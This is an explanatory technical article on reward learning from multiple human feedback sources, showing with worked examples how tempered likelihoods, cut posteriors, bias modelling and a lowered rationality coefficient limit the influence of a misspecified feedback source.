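# Limiting an untrusted feedback source in reward learning with tempered likelihoods and cut posteriors

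## The problem: one reward, two sources of feedback, one of them in doubt

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want an artificial agent to do from their feedback, so that nobody has to write the goal down by hand. The learner infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each way of behaving, higher for behaviour that people like better. The agent, which may be a robot arm, a self-driving car or a language model, then acts to collect as much reward as it can. People can give feedback by demonstrating the task, picking the better of two attempts, giving ratings, physically correcting a robot or pressing a stop button. Designers combine these forms because any one of them leaves parts of the reward undetermined.

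A learner that combines several kinds of feedback needs a model of how each arises from the reward, and some of those models are doubtful. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) cites earlier work which found that people do not want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they drive themselves. A learner that assumes people's driving shows how they want the car to drive will get the reward wrong, even if it also has good evidence from another source. Tempered likelihoods and cut posteriors are two ways to limit the harm from a doubtful model. Statisticians developed both, mostly for other applications, so much of the case for using them in reward learning is extrapolated from work outside it.

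### From choices to a reward

Let φ stand for the reward parameters, the unknown numbers that define the reward function. In a common simple setting, the reward of a trajectory ξ (a sequence of states and actions) is a weighted sum of its features, $R_\phi(\xi)=\phi\cdot f(\xi)$, where $f$ lists such things as speed or distance from other cars and φ holds the weights. The learner starts from a prior $p(\phi)$, its belief before any feedback, and updates by Bayes' rule:

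$$p(\phi\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid\phi)\,p(\phi).$$

The likelihood $p(D\mid\phi)$ is the probability of the feedback $D$ if φ were the true weights. The left side is the posterior, the updated belief.

For the likelihood, most work uses a noisy-choice model named after Boltzmann. The person picks an option $c$ from a set $C$, and better options are exponentially more probable:

$$P(c\mid\phi)=\frac{\exp(\beta R_\phi(c))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\beta R_\phi(c'))}.$$

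The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula as the most random behaviour possible for someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. They also show that the formula covers many types of feedback when the set $C$ is changed.

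For a comparison, $C$ holds the two trajectories shown, and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is $1/(1+\exp(-\beta(R_\phi(\xi_A)-R_\phi(\xi_B))))$. For a demonstration, $C$ is every trajectory the person could have produced. Nobody writes that set down, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may assume the wrong set. Many learners instead apply the formula one action at a time, replacing the trajectory's reward with each action's long-run value.

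Both likelihoods give only partial information about the reward, even when the model is right. Adding the same constant to every option's reward changes no choice probability, so the data cannot determine the reward's overall level. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that, for language models, the reward that maximises the preference likelihood is in general not unique, and becomes unique only when the reward of some reference action is known.

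### Pooling by multiplication

Suppose now that there are two sources, a trusted source $Z$ and a suspect source $Y$. If the two are independent once φ is given, their likelihoods multiply:

$$p(\phi\mid Z,Y)\;\propto\;p(\phi)\,p(Z\mid\phi)\,p(Y\mid\phi).$$

This is the pooled posterior, the standard approach, in which both sources count at full weight. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for four feedback types at once and presents it as an advantage that nobody has to set weights by hand, because the data and the feedback models determine how much each type matters. This is an advantage when the feedback models are right, but if one is wrong, it still helps determine how much each type matters.

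*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest example with demonstrations and comparisons. Its method, DemPref, starts with a uniform prior over weight vectors of length at most one and multiplies in a Boltzmann term for each demonstration, which yields a rough belief about φ. The robot then shows the person trajectories to choose between, and multiplies in another Boltzmann term for each answer. If the data stay the same, the order of multiplication doesn't change the final belief, but it affects which questions the robot asks. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, if the Boltzmann model of demonstrations is correct, taking demonstrations first yields at least as much information as the reverse order.

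In simulation, a learner given one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as a comparison-only learner given 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 on a Fetch robot arm. Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to three helped in the first two tasks. On Fetch, the learner did worse with three demonstrations than with one, though still better than with none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to demonstration quality: good demonstrations are harder to produce on Fetch, and a larger number of poor ones concentrates the belief further from the true reward. They did not test that explanation separately, and their update rule for demonstrations could also explain the result. It keeps the numerator of the Boltzmann formula but drops the denominator, which also depends on φ. Each added demonstration therefore pushes the belief towards weights that score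 its features highly, regardless of how the alternatives would have scored.

Baur and colleagues ran a more direct test, using only simulated feedback. In each test, they made one of the four sources behave differently from the learner's model of it and left the other three unchanged. When they corrupted the comparisons, ratings or stop signals, the pooled learner kept at least 90% of its normal return in the two small gridworlds they report most fully. When they made the demonstrator noisier than the model assumed, the learner kept 38% in one gridworld and 50% in the other (ten runs each, with wide error bars). The learner had only one demonstration in these tests, against 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. But a demonstration contributes one likelihood factor for every step taken, so the number of items is a poor guide to a source's influence.

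### What a wrong model settles on

Strictly speaking, a model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Nearly every model of human behaviour is misspecified in this sense. In *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023) prefer a working definition, under which a model is misspecified if the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct. The working definition is better for deciding which feedback source to call suspect, but the theorems rely on the strict one.

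With enough data, a misspecified posterior still narrows to a point, and the point has a definition. Let $P_0$ be the true distribution of the data and $P_\phi$ the model's distribution at φ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\log p_0(y)-\log p_\phi(y)\right]$$

is the average log-likelihood per observation that the model gives up against the truth. Call the value that minimises it φ*, the closest-fit value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates there, provided the prior puts enough mass nearby and the model is not too complex. The reason is simple enough. A rival value that gives up a little more per observation gives it up again at every observation, and so its posterior probability relative to φ* shrinks exponentially with the sample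 size.

The proof assumes independent draws from one distribution, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that the usual condition on the prior is not sufficient alone. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reports simulations with a non-convex family of models (one in which a mixture of two members need not be a member) where the posterior settled on the best mixture and missed the best single member. Extending the result to reward learners relies on argument rather than proof. DemPref, for example, chooses each question based on earlier answers, so its data are not independent draws.

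φ* may still differ from the reward that people want. Bochkina notes that the closest-fit value may differ from the quantity of interest. In reward learning, φ* is the reward that best predicts the feedback under the assumed model of the person. If that model is wrong about why the person behaved as they did, φ* can predict the feedback well and still be the wrong reward.

### Random noise and systematic bias

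An aggressive driver's occasional slips of the hand average out over many drives, but the aggression doesn't, because it is present in every drive. More data therefore reduces the effect of random noise but not of systematic bias, and the posterior narrows around a value that includes the bias.

Research on people gives good reason to expect bias. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) lists too much weight on the near future, optimism, and the distorted handling of gains and losses that prospect theory describes. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given a simulated person's type of irrationality with learners that assumed Boltzmann choice regardless. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning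 horizon, and the Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good.

A wrong choice set has the same effect. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the most extreme case, the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Models of comparisons can also be wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model typically assumes that people answer based on reward alone, without accounting for which features they attended to.

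*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, however, gives conditions under which a small error in the human model produces only a small error in the inferred reward, and finds the same in simulation and with real demonstration data. A suspect source therefore need not ruin the inferred reward. The damage depends on the size of the bias and on how much weight the pooled posterior gives the source.

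### One weight, worked through

A single reward weight can show the damage. Suppose φ is how much a passenger values speed above some neutral level, and its true value is 0. The trusted source gives 25 readings of φ with standard deviation 2. The suspect source gives 50 readings with standard deviation 1, but each is too high by 1, and the model has no term for this bias. Real feedback consists of choices rather than direct readings, but with a fair amount of data a choice likelihood usually looks roughly normal near its peak, so the simplification matters little. The case is invented, and the calculations assume a flat prior and set each sample mean to its expected value.

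Normal sources combine by precision, the number of readings divided by the variance. The trusted source has precision 25/4 = 6.25 and the suspect source 50/1 = 50. The pooled mean is

$$\frac{6.25\times 0+50\times 1}{6.25+50}\approx 0.89,$$

with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{56.25}\approx 0.13$.

| Evidence used | Estimate of φ | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted source only | 0 | 0.40 | −0.78 to 0.78 |
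| Suspect source only | 1 | 0.14 | 0.72 to 1.28 |
| Both, pooled | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.63 to 1.15 |

The true value lies more than six standard deviations from the pooled estimate. Adding the suspect source has made a correct but vague estimate precise and wrong.

The pooled mean of 0.89 is also the closest-fit value. The divergence from the truth, summed over all 75 readings, is $25\phi^2/8+50(\phi-1)^2/2$, which is smallest at φ = 50/56.25. The suspect source's model fits its own data perfectly at φ = 1, so checking those data alone would reveal no problem. Only the joint model is misspecified, because no single φ can be 0 for one source and 1 for the other. The width of the pooled interval doesn't reveal the conflict either, because it depends only on the sample sizes and the assumed noise and would be the same if the two sources agreed exactly.

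With ten times as many readings from both sources, the estimate stays at 0.89 and the interval shrinks to 0.81–0.97. If the suspect source instead has no bias, but its readings have standard deviation 3 while the model assumes 1, the pooled estimate varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.38. That is nearly three times the posterior standard deviation. Bochkina treats the general case, in which the model is misspecified and the posterior's spread need not match the estimate's real variability. This overconfidence is a fault, but the estimate still approaches the true value, 0, as data accumulate.

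### Discount, cut, or model the bias

The learner can discount the suspect source by tempering, which raises its likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1, so that 50 readings count as fewer than 50. It can also cut the source off and learn φ from the trusted source alone, which in the example gives the first row of the table. Both methods assume that someone can tell which source to trust. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a case where nobody can, in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake.

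The learner can instead model the bias by adding a source parameter θ that applies only to the suspect source and treating each suspect reading as φ + θ plus noise. The suspect data provide information only about the sum, so separating φ from θ depends on the trusted source and the prior on θ. If that prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate of φ falls to 0.14, with an interval of −0.59 to 0.86, which includes the truth. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the estimate is 0.84, with a narrower interval of 0.53 to 1.15, which again excludes the truth.

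Nott and colleagues describe a version of this idea for models that analysts can simulate but whose likelihoods they cannot compute. It gives each summary of the data its own adjustment parameter, with a prior that favours no adjustment. These parameters allow for mismatch between the model and the data, and a posterior that moves away from the prior shows which summaries the model fails to match. In reward learning, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* offers some support for this approach, because under its conditions each refinement of the human model improves the learned reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that modelling human biases helps, but they think a perfect model is very hard to get, so they look for methods that tolerate a wrong one.

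## Raising the suspect source's likelihood to a power

Tempering leaves the model of the person as it is, mistakes included, and limits how far the suspect source can move the belief about φ. The learner multiplies the prior by the two likelihoods as before, but first raises the suspect source's likelihood to the tempering weight η:

$$p_\eta(\phi\mid Z,Y)\;\propto\;p(\phi)\,p(Z\mid\phi)\,p(Y\mid\phi)^{\eta}.$$

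This is the power posterior. It equals the pooled posterior at η = 1 and excludes the suspect source at η = 0. In between, each suspect label adds η times its usual log-likelihood, so 50 labels at η = 0.1 carry as much evidence as 5 at full weight. If a person's answer to a comparison is four times as probable under one reward function as under another, it multiplies the odds in favor of the first by four at full weight and by two at η = 0.5.

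Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, write the power posterior for a suspect source that has its own parameters θ, such as its noise level. The exponent then reduces how much can be learned from the data about both θ and φ, which they consider a drawback of the method.

### A justification from losses

Bayes' rule has no exponent in it, so a learner that tempers needs some other reason to trust the result. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, supply one by treating the choice of a posterior as a decision. Let $\ell(\phi)$ be a loss, a number that is larger the worse φ accounts for the data. Among all distributions $q$ over φ, they choose the one that minimises

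$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell(\phi)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $p$ is the prior. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The minimiser is $\hat q(\phi)\propto p(\phi)\,e^{-\ell(\phi)}$. To see why, note that the whole expression equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat q)$ plus a constant, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide.

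This is generalized Bayes. It reproduces Bayes' rule when the loss is the negative log-likelihood, and it gives the two-source power posterior when the loss is $-\log p(Z\mid\phi)-\eta\log p(Y\mid\phi)$.

Bissiri and colleagues derive the divergence term from a requirement called coherence, which says that the learner must reach the same posterior whether it takes the data all at once or in blocks. They prove that Kullback–Leibler is the only divergence in a broad class that satisfies this requirement. Coherence matters for a robot that updates after every answer, as DemPref does, because otherwise its posterior would depend on how often it updated. Carmona and Nicholls explain that with two sources, coherence means the posterior stays the same even if the learner takes $Z$ before $Y$, splits either into pieces or mixes the pieces.

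The argument allows a weight below one but doesn't determine its value. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, Bissiri and colleagues treat the weight as fixed at one, even if the model is wrong, because their target is the closest-fit value φ*. A reward learner's target is the reward that people want, which gives it a reason, absent from their framework, to use a different weight. Their examples are a genetic study of colon-cancer survival and a clustering of US states by voting record, so the use in reward learning is supported by argument and not by their examples.

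Researchers also disagree about whether the result represents beliefs. Bissiri and colleagues call it a valid update of beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, reserve that description for posteriors that follow from some joint probability model. They regard any other loss-based posterior as a rule for spreading weight over candidate values, which is coherent as a decision but does not give probabilities to bet on. By their test, a posterior is not an ordinary Bayesian one if the sum of $e^{-\ell}$ over every possible dataset depends on φ.

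If a direct reading has normal noise with known standard deviation σ, raising its likelihood to the power η gives, up to a constant, another normal likelihood, with variance σ²/η. Comparisons don't keep a proper likelihood in this way, because no single constant makes the tempered probabilities of the two possible answers sum to one. With η = 0.5, they sum to 1.41 when the options are equally good and to 1.20 when the person picks the better one 95% of the time. Dividing by that sum would give a proper likelihood, but a different one from the tempered likelihood. It would be the Bradley–Terry model with a lower rationality coefficient β.

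A 95% interval from tempered comparisons is not a 95% degree of belief, because its width depends on η, and probability theory no longer fixes η at one, as McAlinn and Takanashi point out. Whoever sets η therefore has to say what it is meant to achieve.

### What the weight changes

The one-weight example from the previous section, where the true φ is 0 and every suspect reading is too high by 1, shows what a weight can achieve. Tempering multiplies the suspect source's precision of 50 by η and leaves the trusted source's 6.25 alone, so the estimate becomes

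$$\frac{6.25\times 0+50\eta\times 1}{6.25+50\eta}.$$

| Weight η | Suspect readings count as | Estimate of φ | 95% interval | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.63 to 1.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.44 | −0.14 to 1.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.14 | −0.59 to 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.78 to 0.78 | 0.16 |

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over repeated data collections, and it equals the estimate's squared bias plus its variance. At η = 0 the estimate has no bias and a variance of 0.16. Including the equivalent of one suspect reading adds 0.02 of squared bias but cuts the variance to 0.12, so the total falls. Including the equivalent of five adds 0.20 of squared bias, far more than the further fall in variance can offset.

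Lowering η moves the estimate only because the trusted readings also inform it. Without them, and with a flat prior, the estimate is 1 at every positive η. Reducing η from 1 to 0.02 then only increases the standard deviation from 0.14 to 1, so the interval covers the truth but is still centred on the wrong value. An informative prior would shift the estimate a little, acting as a weak second source.

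Statistical results for the one-source case agree with this arithmetic. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, describe η as controlling the spread of the posterior, which still concentrates around the closest-fit value as data accumulate and so keeps the misspecified model's bias. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, warn that a tempered posterior can still narrow onto a wrong value.

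McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) measured how the weight affects predictions. They simulated 1,000 datasets of normally distributed readings, tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and compared the resulting predictions with the true distribution. With even moderately large samples, prediction quality barely changed across a wide range of weights. They also proved that, under general conditions, the differences vanish as the sample grows, for any fixed range of positive weights and whether or not the model is correct. The weight can matter in small samples, and in their coin-flip example it still mattered in some datasets of 100 flips.

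Tempering can make one source's predictions look right by overstating the uncertainty about a parameter. Thomas and Corander (2019), in *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers*, fitted a normal model with standard deviation 0.1 to 1,000 readings whose real standard deviation was about 3. With a weight near one millionth, a classifier trained to separate simulated from real data could not tell the model's predictions from the truth. The tempered posterior made up for the missing noise by leaving the mean uncertain by about 3, although 1,000 such readings determine it to within about 0.1. When Thomas and Corander instead drew the data from a distribution with heavier tails, tempering improved the fit, but no weight could reproduce the true distribution and the classifier still detected the mismatch.

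These results would be discouraging for a reward learner with only one kind of feedback. With two kinds, η sets the relative weight of the sources, which affects the estimate at any sample size.

### The best weight for a known bias

The table suggests that the best weight in the example lies near 0.02. To find it exactly, let $s^2$ be the variance of the trusted source's mean (0.16 here), $v$ the variance of the suspect source's mean (0.02) and $b$ the suspect source's bias. With a flat prior, the estimate gives a share $w$ to the suspect mean and $1-w$ to the trusted mean, where

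$$w=\frac{\eta/v}{1/s^2+\eta/v}.$$

Its mean squared error is

$$(1-w)^2s^2+w^2(b^2+v).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w=s^2/(s^2+b^2+v)$. Putting this into the expression for $w$ and solving for η gives

$$\eta^*=\frac{v}{b^2+v}.$$

This is the usual rule of weighting each source by its precision, except that the suspect source's variance includes its squared bias. The trusted source's variance cancels out of the best tempering weight, so collecting more trusted data doesn't change that weight, though it does reduce the suspect source's share $w$ of the estimate.

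When the suspect source has bias $b=1$, the best weight is 0.02/1.02, or about 0.02, and the error is 0.138. Discarding the source gives an error of 0.160, so tempering helps only a little when the bias is this large. When $b=0.2$, the best weight is about 0.33 and the error is 0.044, compared with 0.160 for discarding the source and 0.049 for pooling it without any discount. Using the source then reduces the error substantially, but tempering is only slightly better than pooling.

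Tempering helps most between these cases, where a designer would be torn between keeping the source and dropping it. Pooling gives a lower error than discarding when $b^2$ is smaller than $s^2+v$, which in the example means a bias below about 0.42. At that bias, pooling and discarding both give an error of 0.16, while tempering with the best weight, 0.1, reduces it to 0.089.

The formula needs the bias $b$, which nobody knows in practice, and a later section covers how to choose η without it. Guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. If the bias is 1 and the designer sets the weight for a bias of 0.2, the error is 0.55, compared with 0.14 at the best weight. If the bias is 0.2 and the designer sets the weight for a bias of 1, the error is 0.12, compared with 0.04 at the best weight. Trusting the source too little loses at most the information it would have added, while the damage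 from trusting it too much grows with the square of the bias.

### Tempering as a random bias shared by every label

The earlier model treated the bias as a source parameter θ, added to every suspect reading, with prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting η = 1/51 reproduces that model's result exactly, so the row for η = 0.02 in the table above nearly matches it.

Suppose the source's bias θ is drawn once from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, so that all its labels share the same value. Averaging over θ, the suspect mean is normal around φ with variance $\tau^2+v$. Tempering instead treats this mean as normal around φ with variance $v/\eta$. The two agree when $\eta=v/(\tau^2+v)$, which is the best-weight formula with $\tau^2$ in place of $b^2$. Using the best weight is therefore equivalent to assuming a shared random bias with variance $b^2$.

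Medical statisticians have used this equivalence for decades. They often want to borrow from older trials that may differ from the current one, and can do so with the power prior, $p(\phi)\,p(Y\mid\phi)^\eta$, where $Y$ is the older data. Updating it with the trusted data gives the power posterior. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) shows that for normal data the exponent inflates each older study's variance, just as a separate random bias in each study would, and traces that bias model to Pocock (1976). *Power priors for replication studies* (2022) derives a similar match with a hierarchical model, in which every study has its own true effect and $\tau^2$ measures how much the effects differ. An exponent of one corresponds to $\tau^2=0$, and an exponent approaching zero corresponds to $\tau^2$ growing without limit. *Exploring the Connection Between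 the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2024) extends the link to learners that put a prior on the exponent.

The equivalence lets the designer of a reward learner choose η by estimating how far the source as a whole might be off, which is easier than choosing an exponent directly. In the example, a designer who thinks the bias is typically around 0.1 should choose η = 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67, and one who thinks it is typically around 1 should choose about 0.02.

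It also shows why tempering never corrects a bias. The random bias has mean zero, so the learner has no reason to shift the suspect readings up or down and can only give them less weight. A designer who knows the direction of the error can do better by modelling it. Suppose the designer believes that people drive more aggressively than they want to be driven, and gives θ a prior with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3. The learner then subtracts most of the bias before combining the sources, and in the example the mean squared error falls to about 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the best tempering weight.

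The match is exact for normal data, but feedback made up of choices is only roughly normal, and only when there is a fair amount of it. Also, φ usually has several components, and a single exponent stretches the suspect source's uncertainty by the same factor in every direction. This equals a shared random bias only if that bias is largest where the source is least precise, and real biases need not follow this pattern. If people's demonstrations overstate how much they like speed but are accurate about how far they want to stay from other cars, using one η to limit the bad evidence about speed also discards good evidence about distance.

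### A weight that falls as labels accumulate

The variance of the suspect mean shrinks as labels accumulate, and the bias doesn't. Writing $v=\sigma^2/n$ for $n$ labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best weight becomes

$$\eta^*=\frac{1}{1+n\,b^2/\sigma^2}.$$

With $b=0.2$ and $\sigma=1$, the power is 0.33 for 50 labels, 0.048 for 500 and 0.005 for 5,000. Multiplying each power by the number of labels $n$ shows that they count as about 17, 24 and 25 labels. The suspect source never counts for more than $\sigma^2/b^2=25$ labels, however large the dataset grows, and with a bias of 1 the limit is one label.

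A weight that suits a small dataset can thus do harm in a larger one. In the example with $b=1$, a weight of 0.02 did better than discarding the suspect source when it had 50 readings. If the source grows to 500 readings and the weight stays the same, the estimate rises from 0.14 to 0.62 and the mean squared error reaches 0.40, compared with 0.16 from discarding. Reward learners face this problem whenever suspect feedback is easier to collect and grows faster than trusted feedback.

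If the model's only error is to understate the source's random noise, by contrast, the appropriate weight is the assumed variance divided by the real variance, regardless of the number of labels. For example, if the real standard deviation is 3 and the model uses 1, the weight should be 1/9.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, also derive a falling weight, but without using squared error. They imagine ideal data that follow the model exactly and assume the learner sees a slightly corrupted version. They condition on the ideal and observed data being close, rather than on the false assumption that the two are identical, as Bayes' rule normally would. Close means that the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the two samples' distributions is below some radius. Because the right radius is unknown, they give it an exponential distribution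 with mean 1/α. The result, called the coarsened posterior, comes from ordinary Bayesian inference with weaker information.

Computing it directly would be slow, but it is close to a power posterior with weight

$$\eta=\frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}.$$

The reasoning is similar to that for the random bias. The ideal sample varies around the model's prediction with variance of order 1/n, and the observed sample varies around the ideal one with variance of order 1/α. The two variances add, so the data count as $1/(1/n+1/\alpha)$ labels, which is never more than α. Miller and Dunson say the derivation is well founded when each observation has finitely many possible values and heuristic otherwise. They note that earlier work with tempered likelihoods used a fixed power, whereas theirs tends to zero as the data grow.

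Their simplest example tests whether a success probability is exactly 0.5 when small laboratory errors have shifted it to 0.51 in the data. With enough data, ordinary Bayesian inference rejects 0.5. They set α to 1,250, which tolerates a shift of about 0.02, and the coarsened posterior continued to favour 0.5 as the sample grew. It still rejected 0.5 when the data came from a probability of 0.56. The drawback is that the coarsened posterior stays wide however large the sample grows, and it is wider than necessary if the corruption is smaller than expected.

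Miller and Dunson treat a single body of data, but their method extends directly to two sources. The learner conditions on the trusted data exactly and on the suspect data only approximately, which puts the exponent on $p(Y\mid\phi)$ alone. Their formula then matches the best weight when $\alpha = \sigma^2/b^2$. Their rule of thumb sets the average radius to the divergence that the tolerated shift would cause, which gives twice that $\alpha$ for normal readings. In the example with $b=0.2$, this raises the weight from 0.33 to 0.5 and the error only from 0.044 to 0.045.

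Coherence held because each label kept the same exponent whenever it arrived, and a weight that depends on $n$ can break this. Suppose a learner with $b=1$ and σ = 1 receives its 50 suspect readings one at a time and applies the formula separately to each. Each reading then has a best weight of 1/2, so the 50 count as 25 readings and the estimate is 0.80. If the learner instead applies the formula to all 50 together, they count as one reading and the estimate is 0.14. The one-at-a-time learner has in effect assumed a new, independent bias for each reading, and independent biases average out. To avoid this, a learner that updates as it goes can either recompute η from the total number of suspect labels and reapply it to all of them, or keep the shared bias θ as an explicit unknown. With θ explicit, ordinary Bayesian updating is coherent and automatically gives each further label less influence.

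## Lowering the rationality coefficient instead

In reward learning, designers usually discount a doubtful source by lowering its rationality coefficient β, so that the learner expects more mistakes from it. For example, in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) treat β as a level of confidence in the demonstrator. They set it by hand to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, because they had fairly low confidence that the demonstrations were optimal. Lowering β resembles tempering, since both shrink a number in an exponent, but with comparisons the two can move the inferred reward in opposite directions.

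### How the two discounts differ

Let Δ be the reward of option A minus the reward of option B, and let $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the logistic function, so that the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A is σ(βΔ). When a person picks A, tempering replaces this likelihood with $\sigma(\beta\Delta)^{\eta}$, while multiplying β by η replaces it with $\sigma(\eta\beta\Delta)$. The two are related by

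$$\sigma(\eta\beta\Delta)=\frac{\sigma(\beta\Delta)^{\eta}}{\sigma(\beta\Delta)^{\eta}+\sigma(-\beta\Delta)^{\eta}}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the two tempered probabilities from the previous section. It falls towards 1 as the gap grows, so dividing by it favours larger gaps.

Lowering β to ηβ is equivalent to tempering the likelihood by η if the learner already knows the size of the gap Δ and only needs to find out which option is better. Either way, an answer for A multiplies the odds that A is better by $e^{\eta\beta|\Delta|}$. The two methods differ when the size is unknown, as it usually is. Suppose A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B. With β = 1, the likelihood peaks at Δ = 1, where the model predicts a 73% win rate. Lowering β to 0.5 moves the peak to Δ = 2, because a more error-prone person would pick A that often only if it were much better. Tempering flattens the peak without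 moving it, so the implied gap stays at 1.

Now suppose the options are equally good and A wins only because people's answers are biased. A trusted source estimates the gap at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the one-weight example. With a flat prior, the most probable gap after combining the two sources is as follows.

| Treatment of the 100 comparisons | Gap they imply alone | Standard deviation | Gap with the trusted source added |
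|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight, β = 1 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Tempered, η = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Lower coefficient, β = 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Tempered, η = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Lower coefficient, β = 0.1 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 0.35 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 moves the estimate further from the truth than leaving the source at full weight. β has to fall to about 0.25 before the estimate is closer to the truth than it was at β = 1. More data makes this worse. With 1,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the estimate is 1.77 at β = 0.5, compared with 0.96 at full weight and 0.94 with η = 0.5.

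Halving β doubles both the implied gap and its standard deviation, so the comparisons alone still put the gap 4.4 standard deviations above zero. Tempering with η = 0.5 reduces this to 3.1. The general reason, given in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), is that multiplying all the reward weights by some number and dividing β by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Lowering β therefore only changes the units of the reward, unless something else fixes its scale.

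Assuming a noisier source is equivalent to tempering when the feedback consists of direct readings with normal noise. The two are also equivalent when the likelihood is the exponential of a reward with no denominator, because $e^{\beta R}=(e^{R})^{\beta}$. Ellis and colleagues' formula for demonstrations has this form, as does DemPref's, so their β of 0.3 is a tempering weight.

Ellis and colleagues' choice of β may not have discounted the demonstrations much. Their demonstrator drove almost entirely on asphalt, and the learner, which chose among 64 reward functions, gave asphalt the highest weight available with almost no uncertainty. With the denominator missing, enough driving on asphalt would push the learner's belief toward a high asphalt weight at any positive β. They report no other value of β, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the choice mattered.

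### Fitting β to known rewards

β can also be measured. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback as if that reward were the person's own goal, and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable. They do this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals, with four random calibration rewards and five queries for each. The learner then uses the fitted values to infer an unknown reward from five more queries.

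Their main setting is a 10-by-10 gridworld with tiles of four colours, where the reward function gives each colour a value. They score a learner by its normalised regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that it loses by acting on its posterior mean reward function. They compare the learner with one that always assumes β = 1 and with an oracle that knows the true β.

When simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average, and the fitted learner performed about as well as the oracle. The fitted learner clearly outperformed the default of β = 1 when the person was very noisy, which made 1 too high. When 1 was too low, the default had about the same regret as the others.

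Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases, while the learner still assumed Boltzmann choice. Some were short-sighted, some paid attention mainly to the most intense moment of an experience, and some misjudged how likely good outcomes were. The oracle here knew the exact bias. With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for the third, and regret often remained much higher than the oracle's. For people with both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle, with fairly wide error bars. Fitting β also helped when short-sighted people gave comparisons, but made no significant difference when they gave stop signals.

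A fitted β can therefore absorb part of a bias, presumably because a Boltzmann model can account for some biased behaviour as noise. Ghosal and colleagues investigated when this fails. For each candidate reward, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the biased person's behaviour and the behaviour the Boltzmann model predicts. Where fitting did poorly, the divergence was about the same for every candidate, so the learner could not identify the true reward from the data. For an extremely short-sighted person, the divergences were all close to zero. The model fitted well but the learner still did worse than the oracle, so a good fit does not guarantee that the learner has found the right reward.

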